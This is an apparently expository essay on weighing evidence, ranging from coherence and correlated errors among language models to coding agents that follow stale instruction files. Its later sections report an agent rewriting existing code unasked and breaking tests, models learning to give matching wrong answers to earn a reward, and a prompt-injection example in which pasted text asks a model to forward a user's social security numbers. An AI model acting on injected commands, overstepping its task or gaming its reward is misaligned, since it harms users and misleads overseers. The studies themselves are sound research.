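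The doubters could accept the statistics because the one-in-a-billion figure covered only errors the team had thought of. Suppose one in a thousand experiments like this contains an unnoticed fault big enough to produce the gap. The likelihood ratio then can't exceed about 1,000, however many neutrinos the team counts. If the odds of neutrinos going this fast were one to a million before the experiment, they would be at most about one to a thousand after it.

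In the autumn of 2011 the team repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses, so that it could time neutrinos individually. They still seemed to arrive early. The repeat removed a doubt about how the team had matched arrivals to the original long pulses, but it used the same timing equipment.

The main fault was a poorly connected fibre-optic cable in that equipment. It delayed the time signal to the detector's master clock by about 73 billionths of a second, so neutrinos got time stamps that were too early. A smaller error in the clock partly offset this. The corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS* found an arrival time compatible with the speed of light.

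ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso, had its own timing system. In *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector at the CNGS*, Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012) timed seven neutrinos from the same beam and found that their travel time differed from light's by 0.3 billionths of a second, well within the margin of error. In May 2012 CERN sent a special beam to OPERA, ICARUS and two more detectors, and all four results agreed with the speed of light. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2012) reported OPERA's result from that beam in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS*. The four measurements weren't fully independent, since they shared a beam and a laboratory. But ICARUS's earlier timing of seven neutrinos was better evidence than OPERA's original timing of thousands, because it didn't rely on OPERA's faulty cable.

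Physicists used coherence well here because it led them to look for a fault. They couldn't have learned about the cable from coherence alone. If nobody had found a fault and ICARUS had confirmed the result, they would have had reason to reconsider relativity.

### When a false belief fits

Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron in 1913 with an incorrect figure for the viscosity of air, and his result was about 0.6% too low. According to the physicist Richard Feynman, later experimenters looked harder for mistakes when their values were far from Millikan's than when they were close, so the accepted value rose slowly. Trpin and Justin compare this case with OPERA's in *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*. In both, scientists distrusted a measurement because it didn't fit an existing belief, but in Millikan's case that belief was wrong.

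Einstein made a similar mistake. He and Wander de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron, expecting a value of 1, and stopped looking for errors when they got it. Others repeated the experiment, and physicists eventually agreed on a value close to 2.

A contradiction proves that at least one belief is false, but consistency is much weaker evidence that all of them are true. For example, ten unrelated yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. All of these sets are consistent, but only one is entirely right.

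### Why coherence is not a measure of probability

Coherentists can reply that beliefs that support each other are a better sign of truth than beliefs that merely don't conflict. BonJour thought that if enough independent witnesses told the same story, the story would become credible even if no witness had any credibility alone. The philosopher C. I. Lewis had argued in 1946 that each witness needs at least a little credibility alone.

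The arithmetic supports Lewis. A witness with no credibility is as likely to tell the story when it is false as when it is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If the witnesses are conditionally independent, we multiply their ratios, and the combined ratio for any number of such witnesses is still 1. Ten witnesses with a ratio of 1.5 each would multiply the odds that the story is true by about 58. Michael Huemer published a proof of this kind in 1997, though he later came to think that it defined independence wrongly.

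Coherence may still be a guide to truth when the sources have some credibility. To test this, philosophers needed to measure coherence. Tomoji Shogenji's measure takes the probability that all the claims in a set are true and divides it by what that probability would be if the claims were unrelated. Another measure, by David Glass and Erik Olsson, divides the same probability by the probability that at least one of the claims is true. Suppose a restaurant is crowded on 30% of evenings, noisy on 30%, and both on 24%. The claims that it is crowded tonight and that it is noisy tonight score 2.7 on Shogenji's measure and 0.67 on the other. If crowds and noise were unrelated, the scores would be 1 and 0.18.

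Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure of coherence based only on the probabilities of the claims and their combinations always gives the higher score to the set of claims that is more likely to be true. The result holds even under conditions that favour coherence. Each claim comes from a separate source, and the sources are conditionally independent, equally reliable and at least somewhat credible. The two sets being compared also start with the same probability of being entirely true.

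A small example shows how the proof works. Take a set of three claims, and let *a*₀ be the prior probability that none of them is false, *a*₁ that exactly one is, and so on. Let *x* be 1 divided by each source's likelihood ratio. Every false claim makes it less likely, by a factor of *x*, that all three sources would report their claims as true. Once they have done so:

probability that all three claims are true = *a*₀ / (*a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³)

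| | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | All true, after reports with ratio 20 | All true, after reports with ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| Set B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.34 |

Good sources are unlikely to make two or three mistakes at once, so the main danger is a single false claim, which is more common in set B. Poor sources could easily make several mistakes, and set A more often has two false claims. The order of the two sets reverses when the likelihood ratio is 6. But a coherence score doesn't depend on how good the sources are, so it always ranks the sets in the same order. That order will be wrong for some sources, and a score that rates the sets as equal will be wrong for nearly all of them.

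Olsson's 2005 proof needs only two witnesses who make the same claim. He varies the claim's prior probability and allows the witnesses' agreement to change our opinion of their reliability. Suppose an unreliable witness makes the claim with a probability equal to its prior probability. If each witness has a 0.1 chance of being reliable, their agreement raises the claim's probability from 0.1 to 0.33, or from 0.3 to 0.45. If each has a 0.6 chance of being reliable, it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.97, or from 0.3 to 0.94. A measure of coherence that gives different scores for the two starting probabilities will again be wrong about one pair of witnesses. Olsson proved that this happens to every measure whose score for two identical claims depends on their probability.

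These proofs leave room for coherence as a rule of thumb, though how well it works depends on where people use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which the more coherent set was also the more probable one in most cases, for almost all the established measures of coherence. Some philosophers have tried to avoid the proofs by holding more things fixed when they compare two sets, but if they fix enough, coherence tracks truth only by definition.

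### Agents that reject what does not fit

Trpin and Justin tested one such rule in a simulation. Their agents had to learn the probabilities of cloud, rain, a running sprinkler and wet grass. The agents knew which of these affected which, but not how strongly. In each of 50 rounds they received 100 observations and worked out new probabilities. Ordinary agents always accepted the new probabilities. Coherence agents compared the most probable combination of weather, sprinkler and grass under the old probabilities with the most probable combination under the new ones, and rejected the update if the new combination was less coherent.

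In one version, the researchers randomly reversed some observations, so an agent might see dry grass when it was wet. They also varied how far the agents' starting beliefs could be from the truth. The table shows how much farther the ordinary agents ended up from the true probabilities than the coherence agents did, so a positive number means that rejecting evidence helped.

| Observations reversed | Starting beliefs off by up to 0.05 | Off by up to 0.20 | Off by up to 0.40 |
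|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| 15% | 0.24 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| 5% | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.08 |

The rule helped most when the evidence was poor and the agents started out nearly right. When the evidence was good and their starting beliefs were bad, it kept them from learning. The same pattern appeared after 500 rounds. However, the researchers compared the coherence agents only with agents that accepted everything. An agent that starts close to the truth and receives bad evidence would also do well by ignoring most of it at random, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from checking for coherence and how much from accepting less evidence.

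In another version, some observations came from a biased picture of the world, as if a sprinkler company had played down the effect of rain. Here the rule made almost no difference to agents with accurate starting beliefs and hurt the others by up to 0.14. Justin and Trpin suggested in an earlier paper on the model, *Coherence-Based Evidence Filtering* (2025), that biased evidence can be more coherent than the truth, so that agents accept it and then reject accurate evidence. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rule still did harm in the later study when they made the most probable combination less coherent in the biased picture than in the true one.

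The physicists who doubted OPERA were in a favourable position because their theory was well tested and the fault had nothing to do with anyone's interests. They also investigated the evidence that didn't fit instead of just discarding it, an option the simulated agents didn't have.

### Language models that check themselves

Asking a language model the same question several times can reveal conflicts among its beliefs. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model write out many separate lines of reasoning and chose the most common final answer, a method they called self-consistency. On a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the score of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%.

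Voting helps when a model's mistakes are scattered but its correct answers coincide. It can't correct a mistake the model usually makes. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time, a vote among 41 attempts will be right about 90% of the time, but if the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote will be right about 10% of the time. Because the attempts all come from the same model, strong agreement among them shows what the model tends to answer and is only indirect evidence that the answer is true.

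Asking a model to review its answer worked badly at first. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to find problems in its solutions to school mathematics questions and improve them, without telling it whether the solutions were right. Its score fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. They pointed out that some earlier studies had reported gains because the researchers used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which is outside feedback even if the model never sees the answers.

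These results describe models that nobody had trained to correct themselves. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) rewarded a version of Google's Gemini for reaching the right answer on a second attempt. Before this training, a second attempt at a set of competition problems lowered its score from 52.6% to 41.4%. After the training, a second attempt raised its score from 60.0% to 64.4%. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model rewarded mainly for correct final answers had begun to re-examine its own steps without being shown how. Its score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, and taking the most common of 64 answers raised it to 86.7%. Such a model needs no outside help while it answers, but it learned to check itself on problems with known answers. It may check itself less well on kinds of questions whose answers nobody could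 score during training.

Some of the early weakness also seems to have come from models not checking their answers. Tsui (2025) planted errors in the answers of 14 models without this kind of training. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own answers that they could correct when a user presented the same errors. Adding the word "Wait" after the faulty answer removed most of that gap, so the models already had much of the knowledge they needed.

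Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tried to do without known answers in training as well. They rewarded models for answers that matched the majority of their own attempts. Accuracy rose at first, because the majority answer was often right. With longer training, the models learned to earn the reward by giving matching wrong answers, and their accuracy collapsed.

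## When agreement among other agents adds evidence

A model that checks its answer by answering again may repeat its mistake, because whatever misled it the first time is usually still there. Another agent may not make the same mistake, and its agreement is the strongest evidence when the faults that could mislead one agent would not affect the other.

### What a second report adds

Suppose, as before, that 100 of every 1,000 brackets will fail, and that an engineer has a 0.8 chance of being reliable. If she is reliable, she is always right; if not, she guesses. Her first report that a bracket will fail raises the probability that it will from 0.1 to 0.5.

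She then re-examines the same bracket and reports failure again. If she makes a new guess each time, she will report failure twice for a quarter of the brackets she guesses about.

| | Two reports of failure when the bracket will fail | Two reports of failure when it will hold |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable engineer (800 cases) | 80 | 0 |
| Guessing engineer (200 cases) | 5 | 45 |

The bracket will fail in 85 of these 130 cases, so her second report raises the probability to 0.65.

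Now suppose a colleague makes the second report instead. He also has a 0.8 chance of being reliable, and his reliability is independent of hers. Each of them reports failure for 90% of the brackets that will fail and 10% of those that will hold. Both therefore report failure for 81 of the 100 bad brackets (0.9 × 0.9) and 9 of the 900 good ones (0.1 × 0.1). When both report failure, the probability that the bracket will fail is 81/90, or 0.90.

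His agreement also restores trust in her. After her first report, the chance that she is reliable fell to 0.44. A second report from her raises it to 0.62, while his report brings it back to 0.80.

A probability of 0.65 after the second look is a generous estimate, because an engineer who has misread the scale's units will probably misread them again. If her second report is certain to match her first, the probability stays at 0.5.

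### How sources come to share errors

Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, distinguish sources that communicate with each other, sources that consult the same data or book, and sources that share a background. They treat communication as a strong form of dependence and a shared background as a weaker one, since people with the same training can still use it well or badly.

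In the extreme case, one source simply copies another, and its agreement adds no evidence. But if a news site phones a witness before reprinting an agency's story, its agreement adds whatever evidence the call provided.

Two engineers who read the same test log are both exposed to any errors in it, but they won't necessarily misread it in the same way. A second reader therefore helps most when the log is hard to interpret, and can't help if the scale was wrong and nothing in the log shows it.

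The effect of shared training depends on how much the training matters. Suppose three quarters of engineering schools are good. Their graduates have a 0.95 chance of being reliable, and graduates of the bad schools a 0.35 chance, which gives 0.8 overall. If the engineer and her colleague attended the same school and nobody knows which kind it was, we have to average over both possibilities:

both report failure, if it will fail: 0.75 × 0.975² + 0.25 × 0.675² = 0.827

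both report failure, if it will hold: 0.75 × 0.025² + 0.25 × 0.325² = 0.027

The likelihood ratio for the two reports together is about 31, compared with 81 if the two engineers' reliabilities are unrelated.

| Where the second report comes from | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who copied the first | 9 | 0.50 |
| The same engineer, looking again | 17 | 0.65 |
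| A colleague from the same school | 31 | 0.77 |
| A colleague whose reliability is unrelated | 81 | 0.90 |

Discussion is harder to place in this table. It lets one engineer correct another, but it also lets a confident one persuade the rest, and an outsider can't tell which happened. If the planning system collects each engineer's answer before they confer, it can use the discussion and still count how many of them reached the answer alone.

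### The effective number of sources

Statisticians have a short formula for how much a group of overlapping sources is worth. When we average *n* estimates whose errors are unrelated, the variance of the average (the typical squared size of its error) is 1/*n* of the variance of one estimate. If every pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones, the variance falls only to (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*. The group therefore does as well as this many unrelated sources:

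effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent sources. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 2 in this case.

| Correlation of errors | 2 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
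| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

For questions with right and wrong answers, researchers mark each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then correlate the marks. The correlation describes a group's performance over many questions, but finding the likelihood ratio of a particular unanimous verdict requires counting how often the group is unanimous and wrong.

### Whether people discount sources that depend on each other

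In *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020) asked 100 people how likely the British stock market was to crash within six months. The average answer was 0.32. Participants then read, one at a time, that three economists were certain it would crash. After the first prediction, they considered a crash more likely and the economist less reliable. Once the other two economists had agreed, participants' rating of the first economist's reliability rose again. Trust in the bracket engineer likewise falls at first and rises once others agree.

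Participants next learned that all three economists had studied at the same school and followed the same economic models. Belief in the crash dropped even when the school had an excellent reputation, and dropped further when it had a bad one. In a parallel story, biologists predicted that Norway's salmon population would grow, which participants already expected. Belief in that prediction dropped only when the biologists' school had a bad reputation.

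A bad school is a reason to doubt even a single economist, so part of this effect is unrelated to dependence between experts. In a second experiment, the team told 100 new participants whether the experts had attended the same school, but not how good the schools were. They report that these participants also revised their beliefs appropriately. The team predicted only the direction of the changes, so the experiments don't show whether people discount shared training by the right amount.

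People may recognise dependence without acting on it. Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2025), in *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, gave 465 people a fire investigator's report concluding that a warehouse fire was arson. The participants could then choose between a second investigator who had read the first report and one who hadn't. Most preferred the one who hadn't, especially when all three investigators worked for the same company and examined the same evidence. When the new investigators worked for other companies and examined other evidence, more people considered their reports equally valuable.

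But when participants read the reports, Jimmy's agreement didn't change their belief in arson more than Robert's did. The researchers note that this may be because everyone read Robert's report first, and then had to imagine not having seen it while judging Jimmy's.

### Shared errors among language models

A system that consults several language models faces the same problem, and a different brand name is weak evidence that a model makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

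Models shared more errors when they came from the same developer or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. One likely reason is that accurate models mostly fail on questions where one wrong answer looks especially plausible. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

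Several studies let us estimate how many independent sources a group of models is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 model judges to check labels for an online shop's products. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models look for software that involves cryptography, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions.

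| Study | Number of judges | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages* | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The last effective number comes from putting the study's correlation into the formula. For comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which would make three people equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5 independent forecasters.

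When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Equally accurate models with independent errors would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Using models from seven developers helped little, because the correlation between errors was about 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different developers. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

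Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Kohli judged answers against the majority view of 100 people and deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed. But even where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. Kohli estimates that ten people answering the same kinds of questions were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent people.

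Voting can help even when the effective number is low. The panel in *SynthAVE* had an effective number of only 2.6 votes, but it did better than each of its 21 judges. In the Colombian study, however, a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting didn't always select its answer. Kohli's panel did no better than its best member on two sets of sentences and only 0.2 points better on a third.

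A vote gives weak models as much influence as strong ones, so weak models that share a mistake can outvote the model that avoided it. Choosing the best model avoids this problem but requires first scoring the models against known answers. Kohli found that even weighting the votes by each model's known accuracy barely improved the panel.

### What discussion adds to a vote

Some developers have language models debate a question before voting on it. Each model answers alone, reads the others' answers, and may then change its own. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested how much of the benefit comes from the debate rather than the vote. The study used five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions and compared nine forms of debate with a vote on the first answers.

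| Model | One copy alone | Best form of debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62% | 70% | 72% |

The team explains this with a simple model of debate. Suppose each copy holds ten tickets, six for the right answer and four for wrong ones, and answers by drawing a ticket. It then sees five answers, including its own, and adds a ticket for each. On average three of the five are right, so it ends up with nine tickets out of fifteen for the right answer, which is still 60%. A single debate may move towards the truth or away from it, but on average the copies are no more accurate afterwards. Voting does help when the right answer has the most tickets, just as it does when one model answers repeatedly.

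This argument assumes that the copies respond only to how many others gave each answer. Debate could do better if good reasons persuaded more often than bad ones. To see how much better, Choi and colleagues fixed each copy's answer as soon as it was correct. In one five-round debate about formal logic, this raised Qwen's accuracy from 50% to 68%. But that method requires knowing the correct answers. A practical version, in which copies kept any answer that matched the majority's, improved debate but on average still did slightly worse than the plain vote.

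Debate did help on medical questions when the copies had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, scoring 84% compared with 82% for a vote. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) tests a method that keeps only some of the messages to preserve diversity, and this method also beat a plain vote in most comparisons. So debate can improve on a vote if its designers prevent the models from copying one another, but agreement at the end of an ordinary debate shouldn't count as five separate reports.

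### When agreement is informative in only one direction

A group may be nearly always right about one kind of claim and usually wrong about another. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) studied tools that look for false citations, meaning references that misdescribe a paper or point to one that doesn't exist. An audit of their data had found real papers mislabelled as false. The researchers gave three language models 52 of these papers, mixed with 80 false citations from documented incidents, and counted "uncertain" as a verdict of false.

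The majority of the three models correctly identified 97.5% of the false citations but only 32.7% of the real papers, calling the other 67.3% false. On this set, a majority verdict of "false" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.975/0.673, or about 1.4, which is very weak evidence. A majority verdict of "real" has a ratio of 0.327/0.025, or about 13, which is strong evidence. Over all 132 citations, the majority was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model was right 87.1% of the time.

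The 32.7% shows that asking three models would have repeated most of the mistakes the audit had corrected. It doesn't measure the models' accuracy on ordinary papers, because the test included only papers that the first labelling had got wrong, so these 52 were unusually hard.

The team also combined twelve models' verdicts on a more typical set of 1,119 citations.

| Models that must call the citation false | False citations caught | Real papers called false | Likelihood ratio |
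|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 99.5% | 88.1% | 1.1 |
| At least 7 | 77.9% | 19.1% | 4.1 |
| At least 11 | 49.5% | 4.7% | 10.5 |

Agreement is stronger evidence here, but not as strong as the number of models suggests. Claude Opus 4.7 alone had a ratio of about 5.9, higher than a simple majority's. If only 2% of the citations in submitted papers are false, which the team considers realistic, a citation that at least eleven models classify as false has only about an 18% chance of being false.

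Agreement was far more useful when the sources had different gaps. The team's models could also search databases of published papers, and tended to call a citation false as soon as one database had no record of it. But real papers are often missing from one database and present in another. In a reanalysis covering three databases, calling a citation false whenever any one of them lacked it mislabeled 73% of real papers. Calling it false only when all three lacked it reduced the error to 5%.

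### Another agent or a second look

A less reliable agent can add more evidence than a second look by the first source. The bracket engineer is right 90% of the time, including her lucky guesses. After her first report the probability of failure is 0.5, and her second raises it to 0.65. Agreement from another agent that is right only 65% of the time would raise it just as far, provided its errors are unrelated to hers. If her second look would always repeat her first mistake, any agent that does better than chance and errs independently would add more.

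Language models rarely offer that much independence. In *SynthAVE*, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. By the formula, two judges from the same family count as about 1.3 independent sources, and two from different families as about 1.5. Using different families is therefore a modest gain, which a much less accurate model could easily cancel out. Kohli's smaller difference between developers suggests that the gain may be almost zero on some tasks.

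The choice therefore depends on the kind of mistake the system may have made. If the mistake may be an arithmetic slip, redoing the calculation is a sensible check, because the same slip is unlikely to happen twice. If the system may have relied on a bad assumption or a faulty document, it should give more weight to an agent that used different evidence and hadn't seen its answer. An agent that read the same data sheet can confirm that the sheet gives 600 kg, but the system would get better evidence of the strength of the bracket on the wall by looking at the bracket again itself.

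## When documentation contradicts what is observed

A data sheet records what someone believed when they wrote it. If it rates a bracket at 600 kg, a reader today has to consider both how much the writer knew about the bracket's strength and how much the factory's brackets have changed since.

Suppose 95% of such figures are right when the manufacturer prints them, and each year there is a 10% chance that the factory changes the steel enough to make the figure wrong.

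| Age of the data sheet | Chance that the figure is still right |
|---|---|
| New | 0.95 |
| 1 year | 0.86 |
| 5 years | 0.56 |
| 10 years | 0.33 |

A more reliable author hardly helps when a sheet is old, because even a figure that was certain to be right at printing would have only a 0.59 chance of still being right five years later. Age matters only because things change, so a table of melting points from 1950 may still be reliable, while directions to a file in a software project can be wrong within a week.

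The date of a document's latest edit is a poor guide to the age of any particular line in it. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse et al., 2026) describes a software project whose maintainers edited one document 13 times after a line in it became false, and left the line in place every time.

That document was an instruction file for coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read and change software. An agent loads the file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start of every session, so it reads any wrong line each time it works on the project.

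*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a study of 441 company projects in which developers never modified 73.8% of their AI configuration files after adding them. An unedited file can still be correct, but in another study the paper cites, an automatic checker found that 23.0% of 356 public projects had instruction files referring to code that no longer seemed to exist. Files can become outdated even in busy projects. For 13 days after the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React toolkit, one of its instruction files still directed agents to avoid that version's features.

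### Descriptions and commands

Observation can refute a description in documentation, but not a command. "The project uses logging" is a description, and anyone can check it by searching the code. "Run the tests before you commit" is a command, where "commit" means saving a change to the project's history. If nobody has run the tests for a month, people have been breaking the rule, but it stays in force until someone with the authority to withdraw it does so.

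Many lines in instruction files are hard to classify as commands or descriptions. Xu and Wu give the example "Use print() for progress messages", which is phrased as a command but may only record how the code looked when the line was written. If every part of the program now uses logging instead, searching the code can't show whether the team changed its practice and forgot to update the file, or wants `print` and hasn't yet converted the old code.

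Instructions also depend on factual assumptions. An instruction to run the tests in a certain folder only works if that folder exists. If it doesn't, whoever wrote the instruction presumably still wants the tests run, so it makes sense to look for where they are now.

### Agents that noticed the conflict and followed the file

To see what agents do in such cases, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects, each with working code, a set of passing tests and an instruction file. In each project the code consistently used one convention and the file required another. The agents had to add a feature, which required choosing between the two conventions four or five times. The request described only what the feature should do.

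The choices covered 16 kinds of convention, such as how to store amounts of money and how to signal errors. Each kind appeared in both directions. In some projects, for example, the file required `print` and the code used logging, and in others the file required logging and the code used `print`. An agent that preferred logging would therefore have matched the file about as often as the code.

The two agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI's Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol. Each worked on every project twice under ordinary conditions and twice with an extra sentence in the user's own instruction file, for 320 runs in total. The extra sentence was an instruction to follow the existing code's conventions whenever code and documentation disagreed, and to point out each inconsistency in the final reply.

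| Agent | Choices matching the file, without the sentence | Choices matching the code, without the sentence | Choices matching the code, with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 86.4% | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| Codex CLI | 93.9% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Both | 90.1% | 4.2% | 91.4% |

Claude Code followed the file even though it knew the existing code contradicted it. Without the sentence, it named the conflict in 79 of its 80 final replies, and in those runs 86.2% of its choices still matched the file. In one reply it listed the existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault.

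Codex CLI named the conflict in only 2 of its 80 replies. In 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file without being asked, removing a median of 198 lines from 9 files. The original tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs when the researchers put them back. The agent had changed things that other parts of the project relied on, though this doesn't prove that the new code was wrong in itself, since even a careful conversion can break tests written for the old version. With the sentence, neither agent rewrote existing code, and every run passed its tests.

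Wrong documentation can be worse than none. Mehtiyev and colleagues describe an experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues in which agents chose between a better and a worse way of writing some code. The agents always chose the better way when a written standard agreed with the existing code, 33% of the time when there was no standard, and never when the standard prescribed the worse way.

Xu and Wu changed only one sentence between the two conditions, so that sentence must have caused the difference. But the sentence contained two instructions, one of which was to report conflicts, so its effect may come partly from making the agents look for inconsistencies. That instruction also explains why both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs that included the sentence.

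The experiment can't show how often real files and code conflict, because Xu and Wu created every conflict. It also can't show that following the file was a mistake given the information the agent had. Xu and Wu decided that the file was outdated in all 40 projects, but a team that had just decided to switch to `print` could have had the same file and code.

### A test command that ran no tests

Mehtiyev and colleagues used three instructions that had actually gone out of date, each found in a different public project whose history recorded the change that made it wrong. One gave a command for running tests in a folder that had moved. Another gave steps for adding a component and named a folder that had also moved. The third gave the old location of a piece of code.

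The team then gave agents 22 bug-fixing tasks in these projects. They ran every task with the outdated line, with a corrected line and with the line removed. Two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, each did every task five to seven times under each condition, for 732 runs in Claude Code. The table shows how many runs used the old path.

| Instruction | Outdated line | Corrected line | Line removed |
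|---|---|---|---|
| Command for running tests | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Removing the outdated line separates the effect of wrong guidance from that of missing guidance. For the component steps, 20 runs used the old folder even without the line. All 20 came from tasks with a vague bug report, where the agents guessed the folder from the way the project was organised. With the line, 39 of the 40 runs with a vague report used the old folder, so about half of those might have done so anyway. When the report named the faulty function, 16 of 40 runs used the old folder with the line and none did without it, so the line accounted for all 16.

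The outdated test command did more harm than a wrong folder path usually does, because its failure looked like success. The command pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so the testing program found no tests and stopped with an error. But the agents had sent its output through a second program that shortens text. When programs are chained this way, the computer normally reports only whether the last one succeeded, and here it had.

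In 64 of the 80 runs where the documentation gave an outdated test command, at least one test call ran no tests, and Claude Code didn't mark any of these calls as an error. Such a call can't fail even if the fix is wrong, and in 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs it was the first check after the bug fix. The output included a message that the folder was missing, at least in Sonnet's runs, so an agent that read it could tell what had happened.

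In 130 of the 133 runs that used an old path, the agent went on to run tests elsewhere or find the current folder, usually within a few steps. The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the line they had. The team could measure extra effort only for Sonnet on the test command, where it took about 7.8 actions per run instead of 5.8, and the team treats that figure as exploratory. Sonnet also took 7.8 actions when the line was missing, because it had to work out how to run the tests.

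No agent repaired an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. This isn't necessarily a fault, since the task was to fix a bug and an agent that edits other documents without permission may be overstepping. It is harder to excuse that only 21 of the 133 final replies mentioned the wrong path and none suggested correcting it. The next agent would therefore read the same wrong path, and the maintainers would usually have no reason to suspect a problem.

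These results are more realistic than those from invented conflicts, but they cover only three lines. Each line had its own project and tasks, so the table doesn't show that agents generally trust test commands more than locations. None of the tasks in the third project required the file the outdated line named, which is probably why no agent looked for it. Both models came from the same company, and most of the bugs were small ones the researchers had planted.

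### Why developers rank instructions above tool outputs

A language model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as text in the same conversation. If it obeyed commands in the page as well as the request, anyone who could put text in front of it could control it. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides a command in a web page, an email or a file and waits for a model to read it.

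OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, addresses this by ranking instructions. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from developers who build on its models, then those from users, then default guidelines. Tool outputs, quoted text and attached files have no authority, so models should treat any instructions inside them as information. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes a productivity article that ends with a request to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The model should help with the article and ask the user about the odd request.

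A user can pass some authority to a document. When someone asks a coding assistant to build a feature, OpenAI expects the assistant to follow the project's AGENTS and README files and any relevant code comments. OpenAI also expects it to consider where a file came from, because an instruction file inside the project deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder.

Xu and Wu think this ranking explains their results. Both agents receive the instruction file in a user message but see the existing code only as output from a tool that opens files, so a model trained to put instructions first would follow the file. As this account predicts, agents followed the file even after they noticed the conflict, and the extra sentence, which also arrives as an instruction, reversed the outcome.

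A simpler account predicts the same results. A model may read "Use print()" as a statement of what the team wants, and then older code that uses logging gives it little reason to disobey. It would follow the extra sentence because that sentence states more exactly what the user wants. To separate the two accounts, researchers could move the same line into an ordinary document that the agent opens with a tool. If the agent then stopped following it, the ranking would be the likely cause.

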